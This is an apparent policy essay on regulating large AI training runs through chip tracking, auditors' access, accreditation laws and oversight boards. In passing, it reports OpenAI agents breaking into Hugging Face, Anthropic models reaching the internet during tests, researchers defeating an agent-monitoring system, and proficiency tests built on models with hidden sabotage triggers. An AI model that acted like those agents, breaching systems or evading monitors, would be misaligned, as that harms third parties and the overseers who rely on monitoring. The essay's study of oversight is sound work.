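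According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share work as a unified whole. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers would probably stay below it. The limit also applies to the computing power available, whether or not anyone trains a model with it. But the rule shows that a government is willing to make suppliers ask who will use a data centre and how much of it they will use. A domestic register could require the same information, and the customer would only have to file a form instead of losing access to the chips.

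### Following the chips

A regulator could also list everyone who has enough chips for a large run. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could fill the gaps by requiring owners to declare large clusters and chip sellers to disclose large sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a registry of advanced chips, each with a unique identity, and random audits as the chips change hands.

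A register could miss undeclared runs if owners have to report only the largest clusters. Executive Order 14110 set the reporting threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is 100,000 of the chips in the example. But 50,000 of those chips can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for training, in 58 days. A developer could therefore have crossed the training threshold on a cluster that its owner didn't have to report. The order also required the developer to report the run, but cluster reports are meant to reveal runs that developers don't declare.

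Even a complete chip registry would show only who could do a large training run, so officials would still have to ask each owner how it had used its chips. This is manageable while few companies have enough chips for such a run.

The list will also be incomplete because there is a black market in chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but says nobody knows how many. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example and ended up in one place, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 36 days. In March 2026,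 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

To find diverted chips, American officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a more systematic method. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, and in November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

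The method that attracts most attention is a "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip in Virginia has not moved to Shenzhen, but not which building it is in.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the opposite. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not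 respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is more persuasive than the association's public letter because CSET also concludes that pings could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET also says the method has serious shortcomings and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

Pings are one option in the bill, but the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or a company can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound and applies equally to inspections for undeclared training.

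The committee's version of the bill covers only chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. It would miss a secret run on chips that never left the United States, which is a bigger gap for a register of training runs. A chip's location also reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

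Chip tracking could still produce a useful registry as a by-product. CSET wants one body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and a certified third party to run the servers. A regulator could use those records to find large clusters with no declared runs. That would be function creep, because the records would have been created to stop smuggling. If legislators want this second use, they should write it into the law at the start, as the Human Genetics Commission wished Parliament had done with DNA.

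### Electricity, satellites and employees

A large cluster is hard to hide. The 20,000 chips in the example would draw about 28 megawatts with their cooling, and electricity suppliers have meter readings. Satellite images can show the building, the cooling equipment and the electrical substation. Officials could use this evidence to find an unreported cluster, even in another country.

Energy monitoring is much less useful for finding a run inside a known data centre. On a 500-megawatt site, the example run would account for less than 6% of the power, and a cluster answering users' questions can draw as much as one training a model. The evidence is therefore strongest for the very largest runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which it considers possible by 2030, would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million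 people. Runs just above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will become harder to detect as chips get more efficient. Erben and colleagues regard satellite and energy monitoring as intrusive and would keep it as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

Employees can report what the physical evidence doesn't show. An engineer knows whether the chips were training a model, roughly how large it was, and perhaps why nobody registered it. Staff at a cloud provider may notice that a customer has split its work strangely. The EU's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, and Erben and colleagues suggest considering whether whistleblowers at AI companies need further protection.

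Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against a large company that deliberately conceals a run, because dozens of people would usually have to know about it. But a regulator cannot control when they come forward, and they may not realise that anything is wrong. If the register is confidential, an engineer cannot check whether the company has declared the run. A cheap solution would be to number each entry and require the company to show the number to everyone who works on the run. An engineer who had spent a month on a huge run without seeing a number would then know to ask whether it had been declared.

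### Records kept by the chips

The most ambitious idea is to have the chips record what they do. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that combines activity logs on the chip with regular inspections and monitoring of the chip supply chain. Every so often, a chip would store a small record of the model it was training. Inspectors would later read the records from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared run each record came from.

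This comes closer than anything else to a crime-scene profile, because the trace would come from the run itself. Inspectors would not need to examine many chips either. Suppose a country had a million AI chips, and 20,000 of them, or 2%, had taken part in a secret run. The chance that a random sample of 150 chips would include none of those is:

0.98^150 ≈ 5%

Inspecting 150 chips would therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one from the secret run. But the sample has to come from a complete chip registry, because inspectors would never pick a smuggled chip that was missing from it. The owner must also be unable to erase or forge the chips' logs, which is difficult to ensure when the chips are in the owner's building.

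In a simpler version, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes from Shavit, an auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the computation, so the method protects trade secrets well. But a chip might be busy for many legitimate reasons, which the auditor would need usage reports to rule out.

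In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for Shavit's full system was not yet available and that deploying it would take a concerted global effort. In late 2026 Congress was still debating whether to require exported chips to report their location, which is far easier than recording what they compute. A register that started in 2027 would have to rely on provider records, chip sales and employees.

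### Runs in other countries

A national register can cover a foreign developer that rents chips inside the country, through the provider's reports. It can also cover a domestic developer that trains abroad, because the company is under the country's jurisdiction. It cannot easily cover a foreign company that trains a model in its own country and uses it only there.

For training runs abroad, a regulator will find it harder to get evidence than legal authority. Suppose a French company trains a model in Texas and tells the European Commission that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Texan data centre has the records, and the Commission has no simple way to demand them. AI regulators could copy the Prüm arrangement, which lets European police search each other's DNA databases without seeing the records. An American office that received a report of heavy computing use by a French company could check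 whether the EU's register had a matching entry, and the two sides would share details only if there was no match.

Prüm works because every member has a database and wants the others' help. But a country might prefer to attract AI developers by not asking about their training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that developers could move to such countries unless many countries adopt provider reporting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency to monitor national systems, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose systems the agency has certified. Countries could have a strong incentive to seek certification, because many steps in making the chips each depend on only one to three companies worldwide.

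Smuggling and progress in getting more from fewer chips both weaken that incentive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the means of policing it and that people will get round "any single point of control". This is a good reason not to rely on chip supply alone for enforcement, although a country would find it much harder to smuggle in 100,000 chips than 8,000.

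An international register would be most useful in countries that were willing to join but had no effective system of their own. It would be least useful where a government was hiding a run, because that government would also control the data centre, the electricity records and how any whistleblower was treated. Other countries would then have to rely on satellite images and their intelligence services.

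## What access would auditors need, and would accreditation provide it?

The usual proposal for checking developers' claims about the training runs they declare is to send in auditors. Finding undeclared runs is a separate problem. Auditors would need far less access to confirm a register entry than to judge whether a model is dangerous. Accreditation could show that they are competent, but it would not oblige a developer to give them access.

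### Three different audits

People use the word "audit" for confirming that a register entry is true, for checking that a developer follows its own safety rules, and for judging whether a model is dangerous. Each job needs different access:

| Access | To confirm a register entry | To check that a developer follows its safety rules | To judge whether a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' activity logs | essential | useful if a rule depends on compute | rarely needed |
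| Bills from cloud and electricity suppliers | essential | rarely needed | not needed |
| Questions put to the model | not needed | useful for testing safeguards | essential |
| Model internals | useful for counting parameters | sometimes useful | needed for a confident verdict |
| Internal documents | useful | essential | useful |
| Staff interviews | useful | essential | useful |

An auditor could confirm an entry mostly from records. Suppose a company has registered the run in the earlier example, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips for 35 days. The auditor would compare the chips' logs with the cloud provider's bill, count the parameters in the finished model, and ask an engineer about any week when the chips were doing work the entry doesn't mention. The auditor wouldn't need to query the model. Without the logs, the auditor could still use the bill to set an upper limit on the run's compute.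 With only the entry, the auditor could check whether its figures were consistent with each other, but a dishonest company could make false figures consistent.

To check whether a company follows its own safety rules, an auditor needs to know what its staff did and when. Suppose the company promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before letting employees use it. The auditor would need the dated test results, the record of when employees first had access, and interviews with the people responsible if the dates conflict with the promise. An outsider can read the published rules and identify promises too vague to break, or find that a safeguard fails in the released product, but can't learn from either whether the company ran its tests on time.

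An auditor has to question a model at length to judge whether it is dangerous, preferably using a version without the safeguards that make the public product refuse requests. The auditor may also want to train the model further, to see what someone who stole it could do with it, and to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Access to the internals matters because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere.

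Limited access can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that a model is safe. If an auditor with an ordinary customer account gets a model to carry out a serious cyber-attack, that proves the model has the ability. If the auditor tries and fails, the model may be incapable, its safeguards may have worked, or the auditor may have written poor prompts.

### What Anthropic let METR see

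Much of the evidence about auditors' access in practice comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, under terms that varied considerably.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or from a less capable Anthropic model, was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion without later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

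The October review illustrates how much an audit depends on access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that a model would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that METR's methods would have detected a higher risk.

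Even so, the internal version changed the reviewers' view. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, rested on much deeper access. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data METR saw included benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and the training compute used for pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to a METR statement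 quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Those compute figures are very close to what an itemised register entry would contain, so a leading developer has already shown outsiders the kind of information a register would need, apparently without harm to its business.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

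Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, who wants Congress to demand the full report, they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which parts they have to take on trust.

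The August risk report also shows how a published statement can be accurate and still mislead. Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's internal text put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An auditor with only the public report would have had no reason to object to the published statement.

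METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, a securities filing, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed.

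Access is becoming more generous. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, the six-member team has company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analyses (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the November assessment.

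Anthropic cites compute and training information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A register could manage this problem by letting the auditor see the figure and publish only a verdict, such as "the records support the declared total to within 30%". A competitor would learn very little from that. METR had a harder task, because an estimate of how fast a company is improving its models is difficult to assess without the evidence behind it.

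### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation after an incident is a severe test of auditors' access, because the company has an interest in the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

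Six days was enough to describe how the agents had behaved and worked together. Auditing whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules would have required different documents and probably much more time. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's agreement. If the company had refused, METR could have done little except complain.

Longer and narrower projects have produced more definite results. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR staff member had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

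The prospect of an outside review can also make a company check its own records more closely. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet by mistake, and reported three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found nothing else as serious.

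Auditors could not practically repeat this by hand. At one minute per transcript, reading 9.2 million would take about 153,000 hours, or about 85 working years for one person. Auditors would also have to use AI to read the logs, preferably AI from a different developer. They could read a random sample themselves to check whether the AI had missed anything. But a sample is only useful if it comes from the complete set of transcripts, and the July search went wrong because Anthropic had not identified that set.

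### Independence, money and security

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (use of its AI models), which METR mostly used to analyse data. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI likewise paid for about $400,000 worth of tokens in the Hugging Face investigation.

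METR could probably have afforded that $400,000 bill, which is about 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR says it raised in the six months to August 2026. An auditor with a $2 million budget could not have paid it, so a rule against accepting free tokens would favour large auditors unless public money covered the cost.

Evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access is harder to fix than their dependence on them for money. An evaluator that offends a company may not be invited back, and without access it has little to evaluate. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that METR has not held back so far, but it has an unusual amount of outside funding and works with several developers. A small firm with one large AI client would be under much more pressure to avoid offending it.

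The supply of qualified people is also small, and they move between employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who proposed a national registry with Hadfield in 2023 and co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53 with Ziosi and colleagues, now works at Anthropic. Another co-author of the report has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. A strict ban on recent or future employment with a developer would therefore rule out many of the people who understand these systems best. These moves are not evidence of bias in the Carnegie report.

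An auditor with deep access is also a target for thieves. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An accreditation scheme could address this risk fairly easily by requiring auditors to meet a minimum security standard before handling a developer's records.

### The new laws on auditors

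On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about who may check AI systems. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models, and AB 1405 as a registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called them the first standards of this kind in the country. Despite the CBS headline, neither law seems to require any company to be audited.

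SB 813 sets criteria for designating the verification organisations, and the state is due to certify them by 2028. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that the scheme is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can choose not to seek a certified opinion.

California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California.

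This definition suits checking whether a developer follows its safety rules. It would also suit checking register entries if California made registration compulsory, since the developer would need controls to get the figures right. It is much less suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, because a developer can have excellent controls, comply with every law and still train a model that helps people build weapons.

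Illinois's SB 315 does require audits. The laws will therefore arrive in an awkward order:

| Law | What it does | Must a developer undergo an audit? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | requires audits of AI developers | yes | takes effect in 2027 |
| California SB 813 | sets criteria for verification organisations | no | certification due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | creates a registry of auditors and bars unregistered ones from covered audits | no | 1 January 2029 |

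Illinois will need auditors before California has finished deciding who qualifies as one. California's dates are also late for this industry. AB 1405's deadline falls almost 28 months after the signing. If the compute behind frontier systems keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about 25-fold in that time.

Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws. The report his government released in November goes further, proposing that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Gillian Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers. If the Legislature agrees, California will have compulsory audits as well as certified auditors, but the proposal would still need to specify what the auditors may see.

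OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It argued that California was creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still being developed, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. This worry is fair, especially since the EU and the American states already disagree about how to count compute. But an international standard could take many years, and Illinois's developers will need audits in the meantime.

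### Why a DNA laboratory's accreditation means more

A forensic laboratory earns accreditation for a test that it repeats thousands of times, and proficiency tests show how often it gets a profile wrong. A police force that sends in a swab therefore has good reason to expect a correct profile.

Accreditation could mean almost as much for auditors who confirm register entries as it does for DNA laboratories. The auditors would all work with the same kinds of logs and bills, and after a few tests on training runs of known size, a regulator would know how often each auditor got within 30% of the true total and how often they noticed a missing phase of training.

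Assessments of a company's research or a model's dangers have no such answer key. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rested partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was right to publish the whole range, but no accreditation body would approve a DNA test whose result could almost triple depending on the analyst's choices.

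It is possible to build something like a proficiency test for finding dangerous behaviour. The organisers could train models with a hidden flaw, such as a habit of sabotaging code when a certain word appears, and see which auditors discover it. This would take a lot of models. An auditor who misses one flaw in ten would still find all of them in a set of 30 about 4% of the time:

0.9^30 ≈ 4%

An auditor would have to succeed with about 30 different models before a regulator could be reasonably sure that the miss rate was below 10%. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like those the organisers had thought of. A DNA laboratory's reliability is easier to show because the next sample will be much like the last.

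Accreditation without such tests tends to measure paperwork. An accreditor can check that an auditor keeps records, has no shares in the client and follows a written procedure. These checks are useful, but they don't show whether the auditor can recognise a dangerous model. Accreditation might therefore favour a large consultancy over the two people who broke OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, because the consultancy would find the paperwork easier.

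Their work also shows that an audit can be valuable without a standard method. If an auditor finds a way past a monitoring system, the company can test it, so the auditor's qualifications don't matter. Accreditation would matter only if the auditor found nothing, because people would then want to know how good the auditor was at finding flaws.

Supporters of accreditation can reasonably reply that standards usually develop through use. UK laboratories had been adding profiles to the DNA database for 28 years before the Forensic Science Regulator's code became compulsory in October 2023, although they had long worked to other standards. AI auditors have had only a few years. If California's registry required auditors to publish their methods and report any findings that later proved wrong, it could produce the error rates that are missing now. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that California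 needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and see early laws like SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for better ones.

This argument is strongest if the first standards are modest. A scheme could start by accrediting auditors to check compute records, a task on which a regulator can measure auditors' accuracy. It could add other kinds of audit as good tests for them become available. It should not yet offer a general "AI auditor" certificate.

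### The missing right of entry

Accreditation gives a DNA laboratory no power over suspects, but the laboratory doesn't need any because the police take the swabs. An AI auditor needs the logs, the model and the staff, which are all on the developer's premises. The developer can refuse access to even a well-qualified auditor unless a law forbids it. Anthropic chose to be open in 2026, but a new chief executive could reverse that decision.

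The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a capable public evaluator with this weakness. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Pre-release testing was supposed to be a large part of its job, but Wired-Gov recorded that MPs were already worried in May 2024 by suggestions that it had been unable to access some developers' models before release.

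The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. It warns that, while companies cooperate only by choice, the institute cannot be sure of seeing a new model before its launch or of hearing about incidents, and a company need not act if the institute disagrees with it about whether a model is safe.

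The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about how they work with the institute. It published its report five weeks later.

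The government has preferred to build expertise before writing rules. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness described a policy of developing public capability, partly through the institute, and then regulating quickly where things go wrong. The witness doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit such a fast-changing technology. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the chair of another Commons committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident and whether the government was considering additional statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

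The fact that regulation is static is a good argument against writing detailed safety tests into an Act of Parliament, since they would be out of date within a year. It has little force against a right of access, because a law can give inspectors the right to see a developer's compute logs and leave them free to look for different things in 2027 and 2030. Expertise doesn't substitute for access, since even the most skilled evaluator can't evaluate a model that the developer won't share.

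Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle. The committee notes that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, which are beyond the UK's legal reach. The UK could still make auditors' access a condition of offering a model to British customers, but a company might then delay its British release, and the condition would not cover models that companies never release.

The EU already separates access from accreditation. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't establish whether it is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint experts to do the evaluation. These experts must be competent and independent of developers, but their right of access comes from the Commission. A developer that refuses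 access can face the same fines as one that fails to notify.

Article 92 is designed for models that have already raised questions. A register also needs routine checks, including of entries that look ordinary, because a developer who expects an inspection only after trouble has less reason to be careful with the figures. In the United States, the state-licensed examiners in RAISE Act 2.0 and the yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to routine checking, but neither bill has become law.

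A register law could grant auditors much narrower access than METR had at Anthropic. It could entitle an accredited auditor to see the chip logs, the bills and the parameter count for any registered run, and to interview the engineer who signed the entry. The regulator should choose the auditor, so that a developer can't pick a lenient one. Questioning the model would require a separate power, which legislators could reserve for cases where the entry was false or there were signs of a dangerous ability.

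## Who should run and oversee a register of training runs?

If the regulator picks the auditors and decides which entries they check, the register can only be as independent as the people who control the regulator. The Home Office, the police chiefs and the police and crime commissioners have votes on the DNA database's Strategy Board. A board for AI could copy this in two ways, which differ mainly in whether developers get a vote.

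### Two versions of the three-party board

A literal copy of the DNA database's board would give the voting seats to the ministry that sponsors the register and the agencies that use its data. In the UK, these might be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. All of them already handle secrets, and none competes with the companies on the register. But the institute belongs to the department, so one minister would in effect have two of the three votes. That minister is also supposed to attract AI companies to the UK, and could block an inspection that might embarrass a company about to announce a large British data centre, without persuading anyone else.

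A looser copy would divide the board seats between government, developers and independent experts. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering something similar, an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with industry input. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, and it gets most of its funding from their fees.

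Developers would be useful on such a board because they know how their chip logs work and would quickly spot a counting rule that makes no sense, but giving them a vote would be dangerous. The DNA board needs all three core members present for a strategic decision, and if an AI board copied that rule, developers could block a decision by not attending. Under majority voting they would need one ally, and many of the independent experts will have worked for a developer or may hope to.

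The developers' seat would also create a risk of leaks. If OpenAI's representative attended a discussion about inspecting one of Anthropic's runs, OpenAI would learn that the run existed. Giving the seat to a trade association would help only a little, because its members are the same companies.

| | Ministry and user agencies | Government, developers and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block an inspection | the sponsoring minister | developers, by staying away or with one ally |
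| Who could leak secrets | officials, including any who later join a developer | the same officials, and competitors of the company under discussion |
| Who speaks for the public | the minister, who answers to Parliament | mainly the experts, whom nobody elected |

Neither version has a good answer to the last question. The DNA board at least has the commissioners, whom voters can remove.

Two changes would make the board's membership matter much less. First, a chief inspector with a fixed term should decide which runs to inspect, so that no board member can block an inspection. Second, the board should not see individual entries, since it can set policy from totals, error rates and audit results, much as the DNA board does without looking up people's profiles. Developers could then safely attend as non-voting advisers. The legislature should appoint at least one voting member, whom ministers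 cannot dismiss and who has the right to publish a dissent.

### The parts of independence

A regulator can be independent in some respects and not in others. It may have a secure budget but a head whom a minister can sack, or complete freedom to publish but no power to obtain anything worth publishing. New York's DIGIT office, which runs the state's register of developers, has a mixed record:

| Part of independence | Question | DIGIT |
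|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who controls the head of the office? | the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints with the state Senate's consent |
| Budget | Who could cut the money? | developers must cover its costs, so neither they nor the governor can easily do so |
| Power to compel | Can it get records from an unwilling developer? | it can demand filings and impose penalties, but the RAISE Act gives it no right to inspect logs or models |
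| Power to publish | Can it report bad news without permission? | largely yes, though it must leave out trade secrets and security details |
| Separation from developers | Do they supply its money or staff? | they supply the money |
| Separation from the industry's promoters | Does its parent department also promote AI? | no, the department regulates banks and insurers |

DIGIT does better than the DNA board on publication. The DNA board reports to the Home Secretary, who publishes the report and can leave parts out. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), section 1422 of the state's business law, requires DIGIT to send yearly reports, starting in 2028, to the governor and to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, so a governor would find it hard to suppress a report they disliked. The reports must include any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends.

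The FRONTIER Act would give the federal register less independence from the industry's promoters, because it would put the register in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. A ministry that promotes AI can still supply useful expertise, but it should not be able to hire the register's head or set the register's budget.

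### How New York staffed its office

New York officials chose the Department of Financial Services because it has experience of regulating complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). A financial regulator would also be a reasonable choice to run a register, because it is used to examining companies routinely, before anything has gone wrong, and to keeping what it finds confidential. In California, incident reports go to an emergency services office, which is better prepared to respond to a disaster than to check a company's figures every quarter. Neither agency began with much knowledge of AI training.

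DIGIT had no full-time employees until September 2026, less than two months before registration opened. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the first, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits a register of names, addresses and owners, but a register of training runs would also need engineers who can tell from a chip's logs whether a company has failed to report a phase of training.

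New York may find those engineers outside DIGIT. In November the state announced a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently test AI systems and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). A university centre has some protection from political pressure but no legal right to a developer's records.

The attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately from the governor, shares responsibility for enforcement with DIGIT. DIGIT can penalise companies that fail to register, and the attorney general can sue large developers for bigger violations, such as hiding an incident, so a governor could not protect a company just by telling DIGIT to be lenient. EconoTimes reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, will lead the office's new AI unit, which was still hiring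 in mid-November.

A flaw in this division is that DIGIT only has to "consider" passing incident reports to the attorney general. To prove that a company hid an incident, the attorney general's unit needs to know what the company told DIGIT, but it has no automatic right to find out. A register law should give the enforcer that right.

New York's RAISE Act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed partnership that provides computing power for research, and academic research at accredited universities. These exemptions probably matter little today, because such projects are unlikely to reach 10^26 FLOP. But a register of training runs should include the government's own, because the count would otherwise be incomplete and a secret government run could be as dangerous as a private one.

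The most serious threat to DIGIT's independence may come from the federal government. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would harm American innovation. However New York arranges DIGIT's seats and budget, it cannot protect the office from a federal law that overrides the state's.

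### Should developers pay for the register?

Under section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law, large developers pay all the direct and indirect costs of running the system. A company that doesn't pay its share may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

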